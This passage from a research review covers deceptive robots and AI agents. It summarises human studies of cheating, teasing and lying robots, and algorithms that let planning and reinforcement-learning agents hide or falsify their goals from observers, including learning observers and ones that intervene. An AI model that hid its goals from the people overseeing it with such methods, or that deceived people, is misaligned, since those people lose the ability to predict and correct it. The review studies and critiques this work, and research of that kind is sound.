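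Rudeness doesn't seem to affect people in quite the same way as cheating. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people played 30 rounds with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control condition, stretched its hand. All three offences provoked strong emotional reactions, but only cheating made people talk to the robot more.

These experiments mostly measure how people feel about deception they have noticed. The robot that changed its hand did so openly, and people in the bottle game gave their ratings after they could see which bottle the robot had gone for. A 2011 study by Vázquez and colleagues is one of the few where many people didn't notice. Their robot refereed a whack-a-mole game for 24 students and, when reactions were close, awarded the point to whoever had been losing. Players struggled to tell the biased referee from the honest one. They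 found the game no more motivating or appealing with the biased referee, although slower players liked the idea. Learning about the lies afterwards didn't put players off playing again.

So the added fun may depend on noticing the robot's deception. If it does, a designer might want to make the deception detectable. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose a way to give a lying robot cues like those people involuntarily show when they deceive.

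Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the trick obvious in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*. Turkish ice cream sellers hold out a cone on a long rod, pull it away as the customer reaches for it, and hand it over after a few rounds of teasing. The robot is an arm with a 55-centimetre rod and a toy cone attached by magnets. A sensor tracks the customer's hand and predicts its position 0.15 seconds ahead. The robot then performs five tricks, such as flipping the cone to the far side of the rod or swinging it away in a wide arc just before the hand arrives.

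Kim and colleagues recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Everyone received the cone once directly and once with teasing, in random order. Nobody knew beforehand that the robot might tease. The table shows how the teasing changed their ratings. The effect size is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the remaining variation that the type of handover explains, and values above 0.14 count as large.

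| Rating | With teasing | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Challenge | Higher | 0.56 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Participant's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

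The results match those of the bottle game, but this study had a much larger sample and a comparison condition. People thought the teasing robot was slightly more capable but much less reliable, a difference that a single rating of "trust" could hide.

Besides being deceptive, the teasing handover lasted longer than the other one and involved a rod moving quickly around the participant's hand, which could make anyone feel less safe. A long, showy handover in which the robot never pulled the cone away would have helped separate the effect of deception from the effects of these other differences. Doubling or halving the length of the tricks made no significant difference to the ratings, so the extra time alone probably doesn't explain the result.

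Participants also said what they would pay for an ice cream served this way. Overall, teasing made no difference to their offers, but those who got the longest routine offered $9.87 after it and $4.59 after the plain handover. Kim and colleagues tentatively interpret this difference as a sign of entertainment value. Their caution is warranted because the average offer for the plain handover ranged from $4.51 to $8.06 across the three groups, even though the handover was identical.

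### Lies and apologies

People react worse to robots that lie in words, at least when the lie benefits the robot. In a 2017 experiment by Wijnen, Coenen and colleagues, a robot denied its mistake and blamed the person working with it. The 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and rated it less friendly, kind and responsible, though no less intelligent. Rossi and Rossi (2023) found that 37 people trusted a robot less after it gave them wrong suggestions in a memory game. That result is harder to interpret, since bad advice would also lower trust in a robot that was simply incompetent.

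Lies meant to help people have produced less clear results. In a 2016 study by Shim and Arkin, a robot responded with happy surprise to older people doing a combined physical and mental task, even when they kept getting answers wrong. The 34 participants performed no better than with accurate feedback, but found the task less taxing. The review also describes an experiment in which people did more exercise repetitions for a robot that claimed to have feelings or preferences. Many of them did not consider the robot deceptive, however, so whether deception helped depends on how one defines it.

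Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) studied what a robot can say after people learn it has lied. Participants drove in a simulator with a robot assistant that falsely warned of police on the road. Of those who took part in person, 45% followed its advice, compared with 31% online. After the drive, they learned that the warning was false. The robot then either offered no apology or gave one of four: a simple "I'm sorry", an apology that admitted the lie, an emotional apology, or one that explained its reasons. Trust fell in all five cases. Only the online study, with 341 participants, was large enough to compare the responses, as the in-person study had 20.

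Accounts conflict over which apology worked best. SciTechDaily's *Surprising results what happens when robots lie* reports that none fully restored trust, but that the bare apology, which did not admit to lying, did better than the rest. Esposito and colleagues write that this apology left trust significantly lower than the others did. The conflict may come from their table, which lists a lower *change* in trust for the bare apology. That would mean trust fell less, so the news report is probably right. An apology without a confession probably works better because it lets people keep thinking that the robot made an honest mistake, as the students did when the rock-paper-scissors robot announced the wrong winner.

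This result is awkward for designers because the most effective apology may work by continuing the deception. Even if it works, that doesn't settle whether a robot should ever do it. The benefit may also be short-lived. Experiments on robots' apologies in general have produced conflicting results about whether they help at all, and *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study of repeated failures, not specifically lies, in which no repair strategy fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity after three violations.

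## How does goal hiding work with tasks, uncertain outcomes and learned policies?

The convoy planner and the deceptive robot arm work under favourable conditions, where the program knows the whole layout, every movement works as intended, and the observer can always see where the agent is. Other jobs lack one or more of these conditions. A robot assembling furniture has no route to disguise, a delivery lorry may get stuck in traffic, and a robot entering a new building has no map.

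### Tasks that an observer sees only in part

Someone monitoring a task may detect only traces of each action, such as a sensor reading that shows something moved but not what, which makes it easier for the agent to hide its goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) studied this problem in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*. Their framework covers sensors that miss actions or give noisy readings, and agents that stay private by following paths that could lead to several goals. For such sensors, they proposed a new version of worst case distinctiveness, their measure of how much privacy a setting allows.

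Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, describe a program that uses that privacy to solve a problem they call goal obfuscation. The program looks for a *k*-ambiguous plan, which achieves the true goal while producing readings that fit at least *k* of the candidate goals.

In one of their examples, a robot moves blocks. Sensors on the table and the gripper show whether the robot lifted a block from the table or from another block, and whether it put the block down or stacked it, but not which block it was. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on block D. The robot wants to put A on B, and the observer knows that the goal is either A on B or C on B.

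The quickest plan is to pick up A and stack it on B. The sensors detect a block being lifted from the table, which rules out C because C started on top of D. The robot can instead lift C off D, put it on the table, and then pick up A and stack it on B. The second block it lifted could have been any of the four, so both goals remain possible and the plan is 2-ambiguous. Hiding the goal takes two extra actions. Since either goal could have been reached in two actions, the extra ones don't favour either goal, but they might make the observer suspicious.

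To find such plans, the program keeps a set of all the arrangements that fit the readings so far. After each robot action, it tries every possible action on every arrangement in the set and keeps the results that would have produced the same reading. The number of possible sets grows extremely fast with the number of facts about the world. Five yes-or-no facts allow 32 arrangements and about 4.3 billion sets of arrangements. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is among the hardest problems in a class that can require exponentially growing amounts of memory.

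The block-stacking robot can keep its goal hidden even after achieving it, whereas a convoy can hide its destination only until it arrives. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives the readings only once the plan is finished, so their guarantee covers what the observer can work out afterwards, not how early someone watching live might identify the goal.

The guarantee also covers only whether the decoy goals are possible, not how likely they are. An observer who expects efficient behaviour will still favour the true goal if the decoys fit the readings only through very roundabout plans. Kulkarni and colleagues ran plans on a Fetch robot in a cooking task and tested the program on standard planning problems, but their definition represents the observer as a set of logical possibilities and does not model how a person guesses.

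The same program can make a goal clear by looking for plans whose readings fit at most *j* goals. To show that it is building a chair and not a table, a robot should start with the seat or the back rather than the legs, which tables also have.

### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Kulkarni and colleagues' robot always lifts the block it reaches for. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) covers agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. It describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. The agent may not end up where it meant to go, so it needs a policy instead of a fixed route. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

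Their observer model has three ingredients: how likely each goal seemed at the start, what each action costs, and a number α for how much inefficiency the observer expects. For every goal *G* and state *s*, the program calculates a value *V*, which is roughly the cost of getting from *s* to *G* with a minus sign in front:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = −cost of *a* + expected *V* of the next state

*V*(*s*) = α log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / α), summed over all actions *a*

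The observer's belief in *G* then follows from how much *V* has risen since the start, *s*₁:

P(*G* | agent at *s*) = P(*G*) exp(*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*₁)) / the total of the same expression over all goals

The exponent is Masters and Sardina's cost difference with the sign reversed, but *V* also depends on chance and on the number of good routes. If two actions each lead to the goal at a total cost of 10, and no other action leads there, *V* is −10 + log 2 = −9.3 when α is 1. A place with two good routes counts as slightly closer than a place with one. The published formula follows from the observer's assumptions only when α is 1. For other values, the exponent should be divided by α. Savas and colleagues also note that the formula is an approximation that holds when chance has a limited effect on the agent's behaviour, which restricts its use in the situations the method is meant for.

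An observer with α near 0 expects the agent to be perfectly efficient. One with a very high α expects it to wander, so they learn nothing from its movements and can't be misled by them. In one demonstration, once α reached 20, the program took a shortest route instead of a deceptive one.

A penalty for each state determines the kind of deception. To show the false by exaggerating, the program uses

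penalty = 1 + P(true goal) − P(likeliest decoy)

To keep the real goal ambiguous, the method computes a penalty by adding up the differences in probability between every pair of goals, counting each pair twice.

| Belief in the true goal | Belief in the decoy | Exaggeration penalty | Ambiguity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The agent incurs the penalty at every step, so the penalties on a long detour can outweigh its benefit. To adjust this trade-off, the program multiplies each state's penalty by a discount factor between 0 and 1, raised to the power of *T*, where *T* is the smallest number of steps from the start to that state. A factor of 1 leaves the penalties unchanged. A factor of 0.8 reduces the penalty to about 11% of its full value 10 steps from the start, and to about 1% at 20 steps. Lower factors therefore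 reduce the total penalty for a long detour, and in the demonstration the agent went all the way to the decoy when the factor was 0.8.

### Why this becomes a linear program

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables. Standard software can find the best overall solution, even for large problems. Dragan and colleagues' path-bending program for the robot arm, by contrast, may stop at a path that is better than nearby paths but not the best overall.

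This is possible because the penalty depends only on the agent's current state. The observer's belief depends on where the agent started and where it is now, and the discount depends on the state's distance from the start, so the program can calculate every penalty in advance. It then solves for *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the agent will take action *a* in state *s*. Multiplying each *x*(*s*, *a*) by the penalty for state *s* and adding the results gives the expected total penalty.

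The constraints are also sums. The expected number of times the agent leaves each state must equal the expected number of times it enters, plus one for the start state. The agent must also reach the true goal with the highest probability any policy can achieve. To turn the solution into a policy, the program compares how often the agent is expected to take each action in a given state. If the agent is expected to turn left 0.6 times at a junction and right 0.2 times, it should turn left with a probability of 75%.

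The agent could loop indefinitely through states with no penalty without adding to its total penalty. To prevent this, a second linear program finds the policy with the fewest expected steps among those with the lowest total penalty.

### What people guessed

Savas and colleagues tested exaggerated routes on people recruited online. In the first study, 320 people each saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90% of one route on a 9-by-9 grid with two possible goals. They then guessed which goal the agent was heading for and rated their confidence. The routes came from the linear program, Masters and Sardina's decoy visit, Dragan and colleagues' path-bending method and a shortest-path planner, which made 16 conditions with 20 people in each.

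People guessed wrong about ten times as often on the linear program's route as on the shortest path, and twice as often as on the path-bending method's route. The decoy visit also did significantly better than the shortest path and the path-bending method. The path-bending method revealed the true goal after the first quarter of the route, while people kept guessing wrong on the other two deceptive routes until about halfway.

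The test statistics printed for this study fit the second study's design of 240 people and three methods, so they may have been copied from there by mistake. The main result doesn't depend on them, because with 80 people per method, a tenfold difference would be significant even if only one person had misjudged the shortest path.

In the second study, 240 people saw routes on a grid with four possible goals and also named the goal they thought second most likely. The linear program beat the decoy visit on all three measures (*p* < 0.001). But the decoy lay on the way to the true goal, so the decoy visit was just the shortest path, which is an honest route. Savas and colleagues had chosen the decoy closest to the true goal, whereas Masters and Sardina's formula also depends on how far each decoy is from the start.

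Compared with the path-bending method, the linear program made no significant difference to people's first guesses or their confidence. However, it more often led people to get both of their guesses wrong (*p* < 0.001), which would matter if an opponent could guard two places.

These studies are good evidence that the routes mislead people who aren't expecting deception, but they didn't test deception when moves have uncertain outcomes. Every move on the first grid succeeded, and the paper mentions no randomness on the second. Savas and colleagues also left out ambiguous routes, because Dragan and colleagues had already found exaggeration more deceptive.

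Only the case study of Manhattan included uncertainty, and it had no human observers. The program used real data on traffic speeds, and each state combined a location with the time elapsed. The agent took a shortest route when it had to reach its goal within 30 minutes with a probability of at least 80%, but it headed for the decoy first when it had 40 minutes.

### Choosing ambiguous actions from learned values

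The linear program requires the probability of every outcome of every action. A reinforcement learning program can work without these probabilities and learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Many such programs learn action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well from then on.

Liu and colleagues used action values to hide a goal. Their program has a separate set of values for each candidate goal, as if that goal were the real one. To estimate what an observer believes, it adds up how far each action so far has fallen short of the best action for goal *i*:

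Δ*ᵢ* = Σ [*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − max *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*′)]

P(*i* | actions so far) = P(*i*) exp(Δ*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* P(*j*) exp(Δ*ⱼ*)

The maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in state *s*. If every action was ideal for reaching goal *i*, Δ*ᵢ* is 0. Each wasteful action makes Δ*ᵢ* more negative and goal *i* less likely.

Suppose the true goal A is 3 squares to the left and 5 up, and the decoy B is 3 squares to the right and 5 up. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. Both goals are 8 moves away, so the best action towards either has a value of 92. A move in the wrong direction adds two moves to the route, so it has a value of 90.

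| First move | Value for A | Value for B | Δ for A | Δ for B | Belief in A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 92 | 90 | 0 | −2 | 88% | 0.53 |
| Up | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Right | 90 | 92 | −2 | 0 | 12% | 0.53 |
| Down | 90 | 90 | −2 | −2 | 50% | 1 |

The program first discards actions that make no progress towards the true goal, here right and down. From the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, which leaves the observer most uncertain, so it picks up over left. The first step is needed because up and down have equal entropy, but moving down would take the agent away from both goals.

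The agent can move up five times without revealing anything about its goal. It then has to turn left, 3 squares from A, which is also the limit that Masters and Sardina's formula gives for this layout. The two formulas agree because, when moves always work and future rewards aren't discounted, the shortfalls add up to the same differences between goals as the cost differences do. The new formula has the advantage of needing only action values, which a program can learn without a map.

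Late in a journey, an agent that tries to keep every goal plausible may zigzag between them, so the program drops a decoy from the calculation once moving towards it no longer makes sense.

Liu and colleagues also tried an "irrationality" method, in which the agent balances progress towards its goal against behaviour that suits none of the candidate goals. An observer can see that the agent is wandering but can't tell which goal it is pursuing.

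They tested both methods on 40 path-planning problems and on maps from the video game Pac-Man, using a goal-recognition program as the observer. They scored each route by subtracting the probability the program assigned to the true goal from the probability it assigned to the leading wrong goal, averaged over the route. The average score was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguous one, and −0.13 and −0.009 for two levels of irrationality. All three differences from the honest agent were significant, but every average was still below zero, so the deceptive agents mostly reduced the true goal's lead without putting a wrong goal ahead. The more irrational agent sometimes travelled over four times as far as the honest one.

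Liu and colleagues then showed routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. Each person judged 38 route segments that ended 25, 50 or 75% of the way along. After a quarter of the route, people did little better than chance, even when the agent was honest. Deception worked better with five possible goals than with three. With three goals, people who had seen 75% of the route were slightly more accurate about the ambiguous agent than the honest one, but the difference was under 3 percentage points and Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise.

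The warning seems to have backfired early on, when people on average thought a wrong goal was more likely than the real one, even for the honest agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected the agent to mislead them.

### Learning where the deceptive path goes

Liu and colleagues calculated their action values for path planning with value iteration, which requires a map. A program can also learn action values by trial and error without a map, but Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity method works poorly when it has to do so.

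The problem arises because the program learns the values for each goal by heading directly for that goal, so it mostly visits places along the direct routes. An ambiguous route runs between them, through places the program has hardly visited, so its value estimates there are poor. In the earlier example, this would be like practising two diagonal routes and then having to drive up the middle.

Lewis and Miller solve this by using the deceptive rule during training. Each candidate goal has its own learner, which proposes an action. The program discards proposals that make too little progress towards the true goal and favours those that leave the observer most uncertain. Every learner then learns from the result, whichever one proposed the action. The choice is quite random at first, because early estimates are unreliable, and becomes less so as training continues. Since the program compares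 only a few proposals, it can also handle continuous movement, where an agent can choose any speed and direction.

In tests against a goal-recognition program, the new method reached the true goal by paths 1.1 times as long as the shortest one, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity method with learned values. It was about as deceptive as the version that had a map. In the continuous tests, the older method at first looked more deceptive only because it sometimes never reached the goal and so kept it hidden. A deception score therefore means little without the path length.

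Lewis and Miller also ran a race in which a pirate, again a program, guessed the agent's destination as the agent moved and tried to get there first. The table shows how often the pirate succeeded on the grid maps.

| Agent | Captured |
|---|---|
| New method, no map | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity method with a map | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity method, no map | 79.5% |

With ten trials on each of the 40 maps, the gap between the top two rows is small enough to be chance. More important, the pirate caught the honest agent only about 10 percentage points more often than it caught the best deceiver.

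Lewis and Miller identify two reasons why deception didn't help more. Some deceptive moves made the pirate less sure of the true goal without changing its best guess, so it kept going the same way while the agent lost time. Others changed its guess, but to a decoy on the way to the true goal. The agent's rule measures only what the pirate believes. To avoid these mistakes, the agent would also need to know where the pirate is and predict where a false belief would send it.

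### Putting deception into the reward

Both systems learn their action values from ordinary rewards for reaching a destination. The designers put the deception into the rule that chooses between actions. Liu and colleagues mention a reward that combines the ordinary reward with a measure of deception, but neither of their methods trains on it.

Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained agents on a reward of that kind. To make an agent exaggerate, they gave it a bonus at each step:

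bonus = P(likeliest decoy) − P(true goal)

The probabilities come from Savas and colleagues' observer model. The agent earns 0.9 for a step if the observer assigns a 95% probability to the decoy and 5% to the true goal, and loses 0.9 if those probabilities are reversed. It also earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for missing a deadline.

These numbers could reward the agent for circling the decoy instead of reaching its goal. Twenty steps near the decoy might earn a total of 18, far more than the 1 for arriving at the goal. The bonus therefore applies only the first time the agent visits a place, so circling earns nothing extra, and the agent loses all its bonuses if it misses the deadline.

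A different bonus rewards ambiguity. The penalty that Savas and colleagues used gave too weak a signal far from the goals, so Fatemi and colleagues replaced it with one based on distance. With a single decoy, the bonus is

1 − (difference between the agent's distances to the two goals) / (distance between the goals)

This is highest when the agent is equally far from both. But an observer who judges by progress may not find that position ambiguous. If the agent starts 10 steps from the true goal and 14 from the decoy, and is now 4 steps from each, it has come 6 steps closer to the true goal and 10 closer to the decoy. With the exponential weights used earlier, a naive observer would be 98% sure of the decoy, so the agent would be showing the false instead of being ambiguous.

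The agent in this system learns how to mislead, but its designers specified that it should. They also chose the observer model that determines what counts as misleading. The deception is therefore engineered, unlike deception that appears when the reward has no term for misleading an observer.

The second half of the method uses a graph neural network to handle unfamiliar maps. This learning system passes information between linked points, so once trained it can run on a map of any size or shape. Fatemi and colleagues trained theirs on only six grids, three of 8 by 8 squares and three of 16 by 16, with random starting points, goals and deadlines. The agent receives information only about nearby places, including whether it has visited them and how far they are from each goal. But calculating those distances on a grid with obstacles requires knowledge of the rest of the map.

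The trained agents then handled larger grids they had never encountered, up to 100 by 100 squares, and a forest with continuous movement. In the grid examples, the exaggerating agent always passed the decoy before going to the true goal. The deadline controls how much the agent deceives. It took the shortest path when it had no time to spare, and its detours grew longer with 30, 60 or 90 extra steps. A user can change the deadline or move the decoy while the agent is on its way.

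Most of the evidence for these abilities consists of maps of the agents' routes. Fatemi and colleagues chose the starting points and goals in the grid examples by hand to show the agents at their best, and they did not test whether people could guess the destinations. The examples show that the learned behaviour carries over to new maps, but not how often it would succeed on a randomly chosen map or against a human observer.

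### Several agents that replan as they move

*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) presents a program that plans a few moves at a time, without training or planning a whole route in advance. At each step, the program lists the short sequences of moves available to the agent, scores them, and picks one at random, with better-scoring sequences more likely to be picked. The agent carries out some or all of the chosen moves, and then the program repeats the process. This is called receding-horizon planning because the program always plans the same short distance ahead.

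The designer sets the cost by hand. Moving towards the true goal or the decoy lowers it, with weights that can change over time. In one example, the agent heads for the true goal for 40 steps, then for the decoy for 300, and then for the true goal again. This deception follows a timetable, whereas Savas and colleagues' program calculates what the observer would believe in each state. Another setting controls the randomness. If one sequence costs 1 less than another, it is about 2.2 times as likely at a setting of 0.8, and about 55 times as likely at a setting of 4.

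For a team, the program assigns a cost to each combination of the agents' moves, which lets the agents share a deception. In one test, two robots shared enough energy for 1,500 steps and could use 450 of those steps on detours. When moving took one robot four times as much energy as the other, the robot that needed less energy made the bigger detours. In another test, two pairs of robots each carried a rigid bar through a door. One pair went straight to its door, while the other headed for the same door before turning off to its own.

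In a volleyball example with four attackers, the cost function favoured three running to one side of the court to draw the defenders while the fourth kept a path open on the other side. It did not assign these roles to particular players, so the roles varied with the players' positions.

All of these tests were computer simulations that measured where the agents went, not what an observer concluded. On one small grid, the planner closely reproduced the route from Savas and colleagues' linear program when randomness was low, but that shows only that it can find a similar route. The planner also assumes that the observer watches without interfering. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this common limitation.

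Coordination also takes more computation as the team grows. With four possible moves and a three-step horizon, one agent has 64 sequences to compare. Four agents that plan independently have 256 in total, but if the objective depends on their combined moves, there are 64⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million, at every replanning step. The paper suggests examining only the most promising combinations, or coordinating only some of the agents at a time.

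## Does deception survive an observer who expects it or learns from it?

A robot that always moves towards the wrong goal soon becomes predictable. If there are only two goals, an observer who has noticed the pattern can choose the other one.

Dragan and colleagues treated this problem as a game. The robot can lie, by exaggerating its movement towards the decoy, or be truthful, by moving legibly towards its real goal. The person can trust the movement or distrust it. The winner gains a point and the other player loses one.

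| | Robot is truthful | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | Person +1, robot −1 | Person −1, robot +1 |
| Person distrusts | Person −1, robot +1 | Person +1, robot −1 |

If the robot lies with probability *q*, a person who trusts it gains an average of (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* points per round, and a person who distrusts it gains 2*q* − 1. For example, if the robot lies 70% of the time, a person who distrusts it is right 70% of the time and gains an average of 0.4 points per round. Both choices gain nothing on average only when *q* = 0.5, so the robot's best strategy is to lie at random half the time.

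A person who knows this strategy is still right only half the time. But the robot can't reduce their accuracy below that, because they can always toss a coin to decide whether to trust it. Hespanha and colleagues found the same limit in their game of camouflage.

Predictable lying reveals less when there are more possible goals. Suppose a robot has five equally likely goals and always points to a wrong one, chosen at random. An observer who knows this can rule out only the goal it points to, and guesses correctly 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With only two goals, the observer can identify the real one every time.

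### Six rounds with people

Dragan and colleagues tested the idea in their seventh study. They recruited 60 people online and kept the 51 who answered a control question correctly. Each person watched a disc on a screen in six layouts. Each clip stopped halfway so the person could guess the goal and rate their confidence, then continued and revealed the answer.

The disc followed one of three strategies. It exaggerated towards the decoy in every round, stayed ambiguous in every round, or exaggerated in the first round and then moved deceptively or truthfully at random. In the mixed sequence that people saw, its motion was deceptive in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and truthful in rounds 3 and 5.

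In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than constant exaggeration did (*p* < 0.01). Over all six rounds, the mixed strategy caused more wrong answers than either of the others (*p* < 0.001). The ambiguous path fooled people about half the time, and constant exaggeration slightly less often, but not significantly so.

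The mixed strategy did well because people kept trusting the disc. Even in the sixth round, they tended to choose the goal it indicated. Someone who trusted it every time would have been wrong in four rounds out of six, which is worse than guessing. The study shows how slowly people caught on, but it doesn't test the game's guarantee, which applies to an observer who knows the strategy. Dragan and colleagues expected the mixed strategy's advantage over the ambiguous path to disappear in a much longer series.

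### When the observer plans for deception

Lying carries no penalty in the two-goal game, whereas a detour on a map takes time. The observer's belief matters only if it affects what the observer does. In *Deception in Differential Games* (2024), Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating deception as a goal in itself and for assuming an observer too naive to know that deception is possible.

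*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which both sides reason about deception. An attacker crosses a map towards one of two goals while a defender watches. After every step, the defender permanently assigns one guard to either goal. The attacker wants to find as few guards as possible at its real goal.

Suppose the defender initially thinks goal 1 is the likelier target. On a grid where every step has the same length, its best rule is simple. If the attacker has just come closer to goal 1 than ever before, the next guard goes to goal 1. Otherwise, the guard goes to goal 2. (Where steps differ in length, the defender sends resources to goal 1 with a probability equal to the new progress divided by the length of the step.)

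This rule makes deception useless to an attacker actually heading for goal 1. If goal 1 is 15 steps away, the attacker has to close that distance on any route, so it will meet at least 15 guards. An attacker heading for goal 2 can do better by starting along a path that approaches both goals, because the defender will assign its early guards to goal 1.

If only attackers bound for goal 2 used that path, though, the defender would recognise their goal, so attackers bound for goal 1 must sometimes use it too. If the initial probabilities are 60% for goal 1 and 40% for goal 2, attackers bound for goal 1 stay on the shared path two times in three and otherwise leave it early. An attacker still on the path is then equally likely to be heading for either goal, because 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4. The defender therefore has no reason to favour either goal or to abandon its rule.

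In an example on a 10-by-10 grid, the attacker met 11.4 guards on average. Since it met 15 when heading for goal 1, it must have met 6 when heading for goal 2. Rostobaya and colleagues also tried a defender that inferred the goal with Dragan's formula for a naive observer and guarded whichever goal looked likelier. It placed 11.0 guards at the real goal, only slightly fewer than 11.4, and it matched the equilibrium defender on grids without obstacles. However, the attacker it faced had not planned a route to exploit a naive observer.

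They then generated 200 larger grids at each of several obstacle densities. Against the equilibrium defender, ambiguous paths helped the attacker more than exaggerated ones, and the mixture of paths helped most. This reverses the ranking from the studies where people saw one clip and had no reason to expect a trick. The value of deception also depended heavily on the map. Obstacles reduced it on average but made it vary more, and from some starting points the attacker's best strategy was to take the shortest path.

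### An observer that learns from every trip

Cao and colleagues studied an observer that starts out naive and learns from experience. The observer is a neural network that reads an agent's positions in order and assigns a probability to each of five candidate goals. The researchers first train it on honest, shortest-path trips, and then the agent makes 400 trips across the map.

On each trip, the network receives the first 40 to 60% of the route and predicts the goal. Afterwards it receives the whole route and the true goal, and adjusts itself. Cao and colleagues repeated the 400 trips 100 times with different random seeds, on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares.

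Methods designed for a single encounter soon lost their effect. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity-based policy worked well at first because the observing network had never seen deceptive routes. But the policy repeated nearly the same route, and the network learned to associate its early part with the true goal. By the last trip, the network identified the goal early. Lewis and Miller's method also deteriorated.

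To counter an observer that learns, Cao and colleagues tried an agent that learned too, adjusting its policy after each trip based on the observer's latest prediction. This agent also became less effective at deceiving the observer, because it adapted to the observer from the previous trip, which had since learned from that trip.

Their own method, called Deceptive Meta Planning, adds a second, slower kind of learning. The fast kind works like the agent just described. If θ stands for the numbers that define the agent's policy, then after trip *k*

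θ₍ₖ₊₁₎ = θ₍ₖ₎ − α × gradient of *L*₍ₖ₎

where *L* is a score the agent tries to reduce and α is a small step size. The score is lower when the agent reaches its goal efficiently, when the observer gives the true goal a low probability, and when the observer spreads its probabilities evenly over the candidates.

The slow kind of learning changes the policy that the fast adjustments start from. After every two trips, the program measures how well the adjusted policy performs and changes the starting policy to improve that performance. This is meant to produce a policy that will still deceive after both sides have adapted, rather than one that would have fooled the observer last time.

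This agent kept the probability of the true goal lower than any other agent did throughout the 400 trips. Its routes grew more varied over time, while those of the agent with only the fast kind of learning stayed similar. However, its journeys were somewhat longer, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its continual exploration.

They also ran a pursuit test with a pirate that heads for whichever goal the observer ranks as most likely. They tested the agents and observers as they stood after 50, 200 and 400 trips, with 100 trials for each combination. Capture rates rose for every agent as the observers improved, but they rose most slowly for the new method, which had the lowest rate at every stage.

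It is less clear why the method works. Cao and colleagues prove that the full calculation includes a term for how the agent's route will change the observer's next prediction, but to save computing time, their program omits the second-order derivatives on which the proof relies. The benefit may come partly from varied routes, which the two-goal game would also favour. Comparing the method with an agent that deliberately chose among several routes at random would help settle this, but the test included no such agent.

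The set-up also gives the agent an unusual advantage, because after each trip it sees the probabilities that the observer assigned to every goal. Cao and colleagues suggest moving cash as one use, but a company doing this would not know the probabilities assigned by a gang planning a robbery. If someone spotted the gang, the company might learn where they had waited, but that would reveal only the gang's best guess.

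The description is also unclear about how often the true goal changes. In one place it changes with each trip, but in another the researchers seem to choose a start and a goal once, at the beginning of a run. If the goal stayed the same for 400 trips, the observer could improve partly by memorising it.

### When the observer can block the way

Instead of guessing better, an observer might act. Suttle and colleagues studied one that can place an obstacle at any of several points on the map. It chooses the point that it expects to cost the agent most, given its beliefs about where the agent is going:

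expected cost of obstacle *i* = Σ P(*G*) × cost of reaching *G* with obstacle *i* in place

where the sum covers all the candidate goals *G*. For example, suppose the agent's real goal is A, the decoy is B, and the observer can block one of two passages.

| Blocked passage | Cost of reaching A | Cost of reaching B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 20 | 10 |
| Right | 10 | 16 |

If the observer assigns A probability *p*, it expects to impose a cost of 10 + 10*p* by blocking the left passage and 16 − 6*p* by blocking the right. It will block the left, which hurts the agent, whenever *p* is above 37.5%. The agent therefore needs to bring *p* below 37.5%, but gains nothing by reducing it further. A planner that maximises the observer's error would waste effort pushing *p* down to 5%.

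Suttle and colleagues offer two objectives based on this calculation. One minimises the cost the agent will actually face from the obstacle the observer is likely to choose, which corresponds to exaggeration. The other minimises the highest cost the observer thinks it can impose, which corresponds to ambiguity. In the example, that cost is lowest when *p* is 37.5% and both passages look equally worth blocking. The agent can find the best policy for either objective with Savas and colleagues' linear program.

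This addresses one of the problems Lewis and Miller found in their pirate race, where some deceptive moves changed what the pirate believed but not what it did. On the second of two test maps, the older exaggeration method made detours because of goals the observer could not obstruct, while the new methods ignored those goals.

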